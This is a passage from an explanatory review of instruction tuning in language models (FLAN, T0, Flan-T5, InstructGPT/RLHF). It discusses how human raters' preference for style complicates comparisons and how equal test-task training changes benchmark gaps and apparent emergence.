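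In FLAN's experiments, tuning made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues found this surprising, because their tuning had helped a model with only 3 billion. That version of T0 clearly outscored even the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5+LM on WSC, CB, RTE, COPA and StoryCloze, but on the other six datasets the two were within a point of each other and both scored close to chance.

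Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the conflict. The cause might be pretraining, since earlier research had repeatedly found that gap-filling prepares models for later tuning better than next-token prediction does. Or it might be T0's prompts, which varied more in length and style than FLAN's. This would also explain why adding prompts helped T0 but not FLAN.

Wang and colleagues, another BigScience team, tested the pretraining explanation. They trained six models from scratch on 168 billion tokens each, then applied T0's tuning to all six. The table shows average scores on T0's 11 held-out datasets. The "two-way" decoder is a variant that can use the tokens on both sides when it reads the input.

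| Model | Pretraining exercise | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, 4.8B | Continuing text | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Decoder, 4.8B | Filling gaps | not tested | 50.3 |
| Two-way decoder, 4.8B | Continuing text | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Two-way decoder, 4.8B | Filling gaps | not tested | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, 11B | Continuing text | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, 11B | Filling gaps | not tested | 60.6 |

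The encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps, which is T5's combination, scored nine points higher than the GPT-3-style decoder in the first row. Gap-filling added 15 points to the encoder-decoder's score but made almost no difference to either kind of decoder. The encoder-decoders also have more than twice as many parameters as the decoders, which Wang and colleagues allowed so that every model would use about the same amount of computing.

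However, pretraining can't fully explain the conflict with FLAN. The GPT-3-style decoder is smaller than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model and has the same general design, yet T0's tuning raised its average by nine points. The decoder also improved from 44.2 to 50.4 on a benchmark of about 30 datasets with GPT-3-style prompts, although three of those datasets were in the tuning data.

Longpre and colleagues ran roughly the opposite experiment, using T0's kind of base model and FLAN's data. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM on the original FLAN collection and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It scored 41.4 percent zero-shot, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Since a small decoder improves with T0's data and a small T5 seems to do reasonably well with FLAN's, neither the decoder architecture nor FLAN's data looks harmful alone.

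The combination, or something in the procedure, may have hurt FLAN's small models. One possible cause is the amount of tuning. FLAN's 30,000 steps covered about 250 million tokens, while Wang and colleagues list T0's tuning at 13 billion, roughly 50 times as many. The change of prompts between FLAN's tests may also have contributed.

### Flan-T5

Google followed with Flan-T5, which Chung and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). According to *Transformer models* (2023), it comes in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and was tuned on 1,836 tasks. These include most of the FLAN and T0 collections, along with worked reasoning. Longpre and colleagues compared this mixture with older ones by tuning the same 3-billion-parameter base model on each. None of the mixtures they compared included MMLU.

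| Model | Tuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3B | Original FLAN collection | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| T5, 3B | Public Pool of Prompts | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| T5, 3B | Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| T5, 3B | Flan-T5 mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| OPT-IML-Max, 175B | Its own mixture | 49.1 | 47.1 |

OPT-IML-Max has as many parameters as GPT-3 and was also instruction-tuned, but Flan-T5 outperformed it with 1/58 as many parameters. Most of the tasks OPT-IML-Max was tuned on were also in Flan-T5's tuning mixture. Longpre and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in pretraining and architecture, so the result doesn't show that better tuning made up for the difference in size.

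The four T5 rows are easier to interpret because the models had identical pretraining. Their zero-shot scores range from 35.6 to 50.3, depending only on the tuning. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the base model is weak, even after tuning.

Removing parts of the Flan-T5 mixture somewhat supports the idea that varied prompts matter. Removing the reversed tasks, in which the model gets an answer and writes the question, lowered zero-shot MMLU from 50.3 to 41.7. These tasks reuse questions and answers from the rest of the mixture, so they add few facts that could help with MMLU. They probably helped the model use what it already knew. Training with few-shot prompts mattered for a similar reason, and removing them lowered the few-shot score from 52.4 to 38.7.

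A Flan-T5 model with only 250 million parameters was among those that kept improving on MMLU as the mixture grew. It was smaller than any model in FLAN's size experiment, and its mixture had about 45 times as many tasks as the one used there. Longpre and colleagues did see signs of the crowding that Wei and colleagues suspected, but on tasks in the tuning data. Scores on those tasks peaked when the mixture had around 200 tasks and then slipped, though larger models peaked later and lost less.

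### Did T0 already have these abilities?

The held-out tasks are the main evidence that tuning brought out abilities T5 already had. T0's tuning data contained no sentence-completion datasets, yet tuning raised the StoryCloze score from 48.9 to 94.7. Learning to summarize news or label an article's topic seems unlikely to teach a model which ending suits a story. It's more likely that T5 had already learned this from a trillion tokens of text and that tuning made it respond to the question.

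Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, found further evidence that models of T5's type can have abilities that tests before instruction tuning miss. They pretrained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models of up to 8 billion parameters on the same text. An 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder predicted text about as well as a 4-billion-parameter decoder but did far worse on zero-shot and few-shot tasks. After tuning on the Flan Collection, the two designs performed about equally across sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the poor zero-shot scores came from unsuitable prompting rather than a lack of ability. But several of their test tasks were also in the tuning data, so the encoder-decoders may have caught up partly because they had trained on those tasks.

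T0's tuning data also covered some of the skills its held-out tasks required. Sanh and colleagues grouped datasets mainly by format rather than by skill, so a skill needed for a held-out task type could appear in the tuning data under another type. Coreference was held out, but T0 trained on Quoref, a reading test whose questions require working out who or what a phrase refers to. The tuning data also included Cosmos QA and Social IQa, which ask multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Training on these to choose the most plausible answer could well carry over to COPA and StoryCloze.

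Another dispute is whether a model can train on paraphrase tasks and still be fairly tested on entailment. Wei and colleagues removed those tasks when they tested FLAN on entailment, but Sanh and colleagues kept them for T0. They argue that two sentences must imply each other to be paraphrases, while entailment runs in one direction. One of them also checked ANLI and RTE by hand and found almost no entailment pairs that were paraphrases. In earlier research, training on paraphrases before RTE had lowered scores. This evidence makes it less likely that T0 learned entailment from the paraphrase data, although it could have learned part of it from other reading tasks.

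The amount of training also weakens the case that T5 already had these abilities before tuning. T0 was tuned on 13 billion tokens, only about 1 percent of what T5 processed in pretraining, but nearly all of them came from tasks with correct answers, so T0 could have learned a lot from them. The experiment with one prompt per dataset doesn't rule this out, because it reduced the variety of instructions but kept the same datasets and number of training steps. Reducing the number of examples would have been more informative. If a few thousand had produced most of the gain, it would be hard to argue that T0 had learned entailment or story completion from its tuning data.

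## InstructGPT: raters prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3

Researchers compared FLAN and T0 with GPT-3 on benchmarks. For InstructGPT, human raters compared the models' answers, and they preferred those of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 models of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), so the two models have the same general design and were trained on the same kind of text, whereas T0 and GPT-3 differed in both. But a rater's choice between two answers depends on much besides what the models can do.

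### Three steps of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, choosing them partly by a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. Contractors had written the first prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. About 46 percent of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and 11 percent were for ideas.

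The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had three steps. In the first, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, producing the supervised model. The data was less varied than that number suggests, since the researchers made several training items out of one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it.

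For the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, to agree with those rankings. Ouyang and colleagues define a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked answers, it is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(a,b)}-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)\big).$$

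The sum covers every pair of answers in the ranking, where the contractor ranked $a$ above $b$. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives them the scores $r_\theta(x,a)$ and $r_\theta(x,b)$. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine, and dividing by that number stops long rankings from dominating. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that the contractor prefers $a$.

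Suppose the reward model gives one answer 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)=0.73$, so the model predicts that a contractor will choose the first answer 73 percent of the time. If the contractor did choose it, the pair adds $-\log 0.73=0.31$ to the sum. If the contractor chose the other answer, the pair adds 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, which is about the rate predicted for a one-point difference.

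The third step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human work. The supervised model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It maximizes

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\big].$$

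$\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model gave it. The first term is the reward. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the supervised model, which discourages odd text that happens to score well. The penalty is mild. With OpenAI's setting of $\beta=0.02$, making an answer 1,000 times more likely than it was under the supervised model lowers the score by $0.02\times\log 1000=0.14$ points. A reward gap of that size predicts that raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer by only 53 to 47. The last term, with $\gamma=27.8$, rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text.

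All three sizes of InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model in training, which simplified the comparison between sizes and saved compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was therefore trained on scores from a model almost five times its size.

### What the raters compared

The researchers evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the answers to each prompt. The main measure was how often they preferred a model's answer to that of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group.

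The famous result for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT comes from comparing it and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the same supervised model, which the small InstructGPT beat more often than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues describe a direct comparison with GPT-3 only for the largest InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

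Comparing two models through a third can mislead, because one may do well against the third for reasons that don't apply to other opponents. Other figures in the paper allow a rough check. The largest InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73.4 percent of the time, and a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data beat it 29.8 percent of the time. These rates are odds of 2.76 and 0.42. If raters judged all the models on a single scale of quality, an assumption built into the reward model, the ratio of those odds implies that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN version 87 percent of the time. In a direct comparison it won 78 percent. The same calculation for a version tuned on T0's data predicts 88 percent, against 79 measured. Both predictions had the right winner but overestimated how often it won. Raters therefore probably do prefer the small model to GPT-3, but by an uncertain margin.

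Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text to place before the user's request that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they kept the candidate with the highest reward-model score. Adding this text cut the largest InstructGPT model's win rate against GPT-3 from 85 to 71 percent, so a good part of the original gap came from GPT-3 failing to follow instructions. A longer search might have cut it further. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 with the added text.

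The prompts could also have been unfair to GPT-3, since customers had written them for an instruction-tuned model. The researchers therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these are unfinished documents for the model to continue, such as a list that begins "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." The results hardly changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage goes beyond recognizing an instruction.

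InstructGPT was trained by 40 contractors, whose tastes are shared at least by other contractors of this sort. Raters from the same agencies who had produced no training data, and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors predicted a fifth group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they had learned from. It is less clear whether customers share these tastes, because raters had to guess what the author of each prompt wanted.

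Some of the raters' more specific judgments are hard to attribute to personal taste. When a task called for using only the information in the prompt, as in a summary, raters found made-up information in 21 percent of InstructGPT outputs and 41 percent of GPT-3 outputs, pooled across all model sizes.

### The same GPT-3 with FLAN's and T0's data

OpenAI also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples from each and keeping the version with the highest reward model score. Every model in this comparison started from the same GPT-3, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the results.

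Raters preferred both versions to plain GPT-3 and liked them about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Both did worse than the supervised model, which had learned from only 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN version won 29.8 percent of the time against it, and the T0 version won 26.8 percent.

Ouyang and colleagues blame the choice of tasks. Public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A model trained to give short, gradable answers is badly prepared to write a story, however many examples it has seen. The researchers also suspect that public datasets contain too narrow a range of inputs.

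InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same service. The order can reverse on a benchmark such as RTE, where the largest InstructGPT scored 66.8 zero-shot and 76.5 few-shot. The much smaller T0, tuned without entailment data, reached a median of 81.2 with different prompts. Neither kind of tuning data is better in general. Each produced a model that did well on requests like those in its tuning data, which favors the view that tuning mostly determines which of a model's abilities are easy to bring out.

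### Preferred, but less able

Raters can prefer a small model overall even if a larger model usually gives the better answer when both try to answer. Suppose the large model answers only 40 percent of requests and otherwise continues the prompt with more requests. Raters prefer its answers to the small model's 70 percent of the time, but it loses every comparison in which it doesn't answer. The large model then wins $0.4\times0.7=28$ percent of comparisons, and the small one wins the other 72 percent.

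Benchmark scores suggest that something like this happened. The table compares the large GPT-3 with the 1.3-billion-parameter model before and after OpenAI tuned it. In SST, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP, it answers questions about a passage, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. Scores for the first four datasets are percentages of correct answers. The next three measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the translation score is BLEU.

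| Dataset | GPT-3 1.3B, zero-shot | InstructGPT 1.3B, zero-shot | GPT-3 175B, zero-shot | GPT-3 1.3B, few-shot | InstructGPT 1.3B, few-shot | GPT-3 175B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 94.4 |
| WSC | 56.7 | 69.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.4 |
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
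| QuAC | 32.1 | 35.0 | 42.6 | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| SQuADv2 | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

The large GPT-3 wins all 16 comparisons with the small InstructGPT that raters preferred. (The table leaves out two summarization datasets, because the paper prints identical scores for both and at least one row must be a mistake.)

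On SST, tuning raised the small model's zero-shot score by 22 points, slightly less than the 25 points that worked examples added to the untuned model's score. Once both models had examples, tuning added nothing. The model could already judge reviews before tuning, and tuning let it do so without examples. WSC is the main candidate for an ability that tuning improved, but the few-shot gain there was only six questions out of 104.

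Tuning also lowered some scores. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, and they greatly reduced it by adding pretraining text to the last step of training. Reinforcement learning alone cut the largest model's few-shot score on SQuADv2 from 69.8 to 52.0, but with pretraining text added the score was 69.9. Even then, its zero-shot score on DROP still fell from 27.5 to 15.2. With worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell only from 35.3 to 33.3, so the tuned model had kept most of the ability but didn't use it without them.

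TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, is closer to what the raters cared about. In the human evaluation, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, while the researchers' other reinforcement-learning models improved. The automatic scores are more mixed. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the small model's share of true answers fell from 31 to 30 percent, but its share of answers both true and informative rose from 19 to 29 percent. For the largest model, the share both true and informative rose from 25 to 69 percent. A 1.3-billion-parameter version trained without the pretraining text reached 52 percent, so at least by the automatic measure, the small model's weak result is partly due to its training method as well as its size.

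Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested ability more directly in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They gave models a sentence containing up to ten insults and told them to delete up to three particular words and leave the rest unchanged. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the correct sentence. The sizes of the three smaller models are outside estimates, since OpenAI didn't disclose them.

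| | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 |
| InstructGPT | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 |

The small InstructGPT models succeeded 1.6 to 5.4 percent of the time, while the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time. Success depended almost entirely on size rather than tuning. The prompt suits a base model because it describes the correction and then supplies the opening of the corrected sentence for the model to continue. GPT-3 could therefore easily identify the task, so the scores mostly reflect whether a model could perform it.

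The task is narrow and artificial, and the InstructGPT models that Scheurer and colleagues used through OpenAI's public interface may differ a little from those in the paper. OpenAI says it trained the public versions on the same human feedback with a slightly different method. Tuning did not make the large model any better at following a precise editing instruction, but it greatly improved the model's results in a preference test in Scheurer and colleagues' study. One of the researchers compared summaries of 100 Reddit posts with summaries written by people. GPT-3's summaries won 19 percent of the time, and those of the equally large InstructGPT won 35 percent.

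### How much raters reward style

If raters respond to the style of an answer as well as its content, a small model can win by learning the style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's base model LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on answers collected from ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

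On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Using larger base models improved both the benchmark results and the ratings, but adding more imitation data didn't help.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily tuned imitation model did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 percent of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain how one machine-learning method improves on another, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right and the imitation model's is entirely wrong. The crowd workers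 were unlikely to catch such errors without expert knowledge or a lot of time.

Raters can miss plainer mistakes too. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), short, correct answers received an Elo rating of 963 from crowd workers, and short answers with several major factual errors received 955. An eight-point gap means that the correct answer should be preferred about 51 percent of the time. Experts were better at finding the errors, though they missed some.

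Reinforcement learning can amplify raters' preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced much longer and more heavily formatted answers after training against a reward model built from English-language preferences. The researchers suspect that their raters favored longer answers and that training amplified this preference, since the answers grew well beyond the lengths in the reward model's data. With a reward model built from multilingual preferences, answers became slightly shorter, so the effect depends on which preferences are used.

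InstructGPT shows some sign of the same process. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges because they told contractors to reward humility and the reward model learned that preference.

Among current models, an answer's style is still correlated with whether it wins votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from a French government website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning, after controlling for length, vocabulary, other formatting and which model wrote it. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17 percent higher odds. Adjusting for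 these features moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking.

The study is observational, and good models may use bold text because it makes an answer clearer. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of benchmark results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adjusting for style lowered the correlation to 0.64. Votes among models that all follow instructions are therefore useful evidence of ability. The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was harder to interpret because only InstructGPT had been trained to follow instructions.

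Expert raters can do considerably better than a crowd. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers chose between pairs of answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had generated the answers at three levels of quality, and the lawyers' combined choices nearly matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. However, all the answers came from one model and the researchers varied only the prompts, so the differences in quality did not reflect differences in the model's abilities. Even excellent raters measure what a model produced on request, which may fall well short of what it could produce.

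### The claim that tuning "unlocks" abilities

In January 2022, OpenAI said that tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the procedure had only a "limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2 percent as much compute and data.

The half of this argument about compute is weak, because 2 percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute is still a large amount. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 27 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60, about twice as much, so the compute figures don't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model something new.

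The small amount of data is a better argument that fine-tuning added very few facts to the model. Contractors' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts they had written themselves and 88 for customers' prompts, or roughly 600,000 tokens in all. That is two tokens for every million that GPT-3 was pretrained on. In the reinforcement-learning step, the model was trained on its own answers, and the only new information about them was a score. A fact that InstructGPT can state, such as the capital of Mongolia, therefore almost certainly came from pretraining.

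A skill or habit may take much less data to teach than a body of facts. A few thousand examples could be enough to teach a model to keep to a length limit or check a summary against its source, if it already has the component skills. The cost argument doesn't rule this out, because it sets only an upper limit on how much the model learned from tuning.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed other inexpensive ways to improve models and found that most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. In one of their examples, a small amount of tuning teaches a model to use a web browser, which lets it answer questions about events after its pretraining ended. No prompt could have drawn those answers out of the base model on its own.

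Gudibande and colleagues side with OpenAI. They describe tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge, a view close to the claim that later training mainly selects a style. Their main evidence is that broad imitation failed to improve any benchmark. Their results on Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, are less one-sided:

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
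|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Tuning on 6,000 short examples closed more than half of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap with it, at trivial cost. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for questions similar to ten from the benchmark's development data, so the examples may have taught the model some relevant facts. Or they may have taught it only to reply in a few words, which matters because answers must match exactly to get credit. The drop after broad tuning is ambiguous too, because a model that has learned to chat can lose points for putting a correct name in a paragraph, even if it has forgotten nothing. The paper describes the test as zero-shot in one place and as including three examples in another, and which is correct affects how much of the gain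 could come from format. Checking whether the same replies contain the right fact anywhere would help to separate knowledge from format.

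## Comparing models after equal preparation

Training LLaMA on the 6,000 short questions that improved its recall of facts is an example of test-task training, which uses data that resemble a benchmark's task but not the benchmark's own test items. It isn't cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare when only one model has had it. Most comparisons between an instruction-tuned model and untuned GPT-3 have this problem to some degree. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed giving every model the same test-task training before evaluating any of them.

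### Fifty-six models, before and after practice

The researchers took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report mixing instruction data into pretraining, rewriting pretraining text to look more like questions and answers, or choosing the mixture of text that gave the best benchmark scores. A base model made this way has had test-task training even without instruction tuning.

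The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For each test, the researchers fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon.$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is its pretraining compute, estimated from its parameter count and number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the chance level $r$ until $\log C$ reaches the threshold $c_e$, and then rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The important number is $\theta$, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

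Before tuning, the newer models' lead over older ones was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then tuned all 56 models for three passes over the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the tuning, and many that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points.

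Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the gap on purpose. They tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the untuned originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups got the full practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that practice caused the original gap. The method assumes that practice has diminishing returns and that the researchers used enough of it, since otherwise a model with a head start would keep its lead.

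The practice data also has to resemble the test. MMLU Pro is a harder version with ten answer options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. On this test, equal tuning only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. A small lead also remained on the hardest problems of a competition-math benchmark, where the practice data had much less mathematical notation than the test.

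Instruction-tuned models can still differ in how well they have been prepared for benchmarks. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same extra training, those leads shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers in early 2023 tuned their models to please human raters, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT, and began tuning for benchmarks only later.

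### Knowledge that a multiple-choice test hides

MMLU prompts list four answer options, and the model chooses one. Many other benchmarks show only the question and use rank classification, so the options never appear side by side in the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran three benchmarks both ways. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Options not shown | Options shown | Options shown, after equal tuning |
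|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Before any tuning, older models did about as well as newer ones of equal compute when the answer options were hidden. The older models therefore had about as much of the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test, but were worse at using a list of lettered options. This also makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorized the test questions, since memorized answers should help in either format.

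This matters for comparing FLAN with GPT-3, because only FLAN's prompts listed the answer choices for science questions. Listing the choices may help only a model that has been trained on such lists. LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, is older than nearly all the models in this study and might have done no better with the lists than without them.

### Jumps that practice moves

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models score at chance and larger ones suddenly do much better, so that the improvement can't be predicted from the small models' scores. Untuned models show this pattern on MMLU and GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during tuning and recorded where scores began to rise above chance. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The last column shows how much of the variation in MMLU scores that line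 explains.

| Practice questions | Pretraining compute at which scores leave chance (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3\times10^{22}$ | 63% |
| 6,400 | $5.6\times10^{21}$ | 80% |
| 16,000 | $1.1\times10^{21}$ | 91% |
| 64,000 | $5.6\times10^{20}$ | 95% |

Practice lowered the threshold by a factor of 23. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice problems lowered it by a factor of 17, from $2.2\times10^{22}$ to $1.3\times10^{21}$. The share of variation that a straight line explains rose from 52 to 86 percent.

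In one version of their abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that emergence "largely vanish[es]" after this adjustment. In the conference version, they make the more cautious claim that it disappears gradually, which fits the numbers better, especially on GSM8K. Even after the most practice, the fit has a threshold, but it is so low that most of the models are above it.

The jump in MMLU scores remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability a model assigns to each option. All-or-nothing scoring, which other researchers had blamed for such jumps, therefore doesn't explain this one. When the team hid the answer options, scores rose smoothly without any tuning. This suggests that the sudden improvement came largely from models learning to handle the multiple-choice format, while their knowledge had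 been growing steadily.

### A tuned small model against an untuned large one

EleutherAI's Pythia models illustrate how a small tuned model can beat a large untuned one. Every untuned Pythia model, up to the largest with 12 billion parameters, scores no better than guessing on MMLU. After tuning on 64,000 practice questions, models begin to score above chance at about the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. If Pythia follows that trend, a tuned 1.4-billion-parameter version should beat the untuned 12-billion-parameter one. But if both get the same tuning, the larger one should lead again, because accuracy after tuning rises steadily with compute.

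Comparisons between model families can mislead in the same way. Before tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Pythia and Meta's Llama 2 at any given level of compute. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, while Pythia's pretraining data probably contained very little that resembled the tests. After equal tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

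These MMLU results support the view that the small models' abilities were latent. The practice questions came from other benchmarks and can't have covered much of MMLU's 57 subjects, yet training on them raised the scores of models that had been guessing. After tuning, pretraining compute and the date of training together explained 99 percent of the variation in scores. Because all the models were tuned on the same questions, the differences between them must come from pretraining, although a better-pretrained model might also learn more from the same tuning. The experiment with hidden options is stronger evidence, because it revealed the older models' knowledge without changing any parameters.

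If tuning on 64,000 questions can bring out what a small model learned in pretraining, it can do the same for a large model, which usually learned more. When a small tuned model beats a large untuned one, the result therefore shows that the large model was poorly prepared for the test, not that the small model is better.

GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Tuning on six hundred thousand math problems could teach a model solution methods it had never learned, which may be why older models caught up. Giving every model the same tuning can't rule this out.

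### Instructions stripped of their meaning

If tuning mainly teaches a model how to give its answer, the wording of the instructions may matter less than the answer format they convey. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by tuning models on instructions with most of the meaning removed. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on 756 tasks from the Super-Natural Instructions collection and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally includes a definition of the task and two worked examples.

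For classification tasks, Kung and Peng cut each task's definition down to the list of permitted answers. For a task that asks which of two possible middle sentences makes a story incoherent, the stripped definition reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require writing, they deleted the definition. Models tuned and tested on these stripped definitions scored almost as well as models given the full ones, whether tuning included 10 examples of each task or 800.

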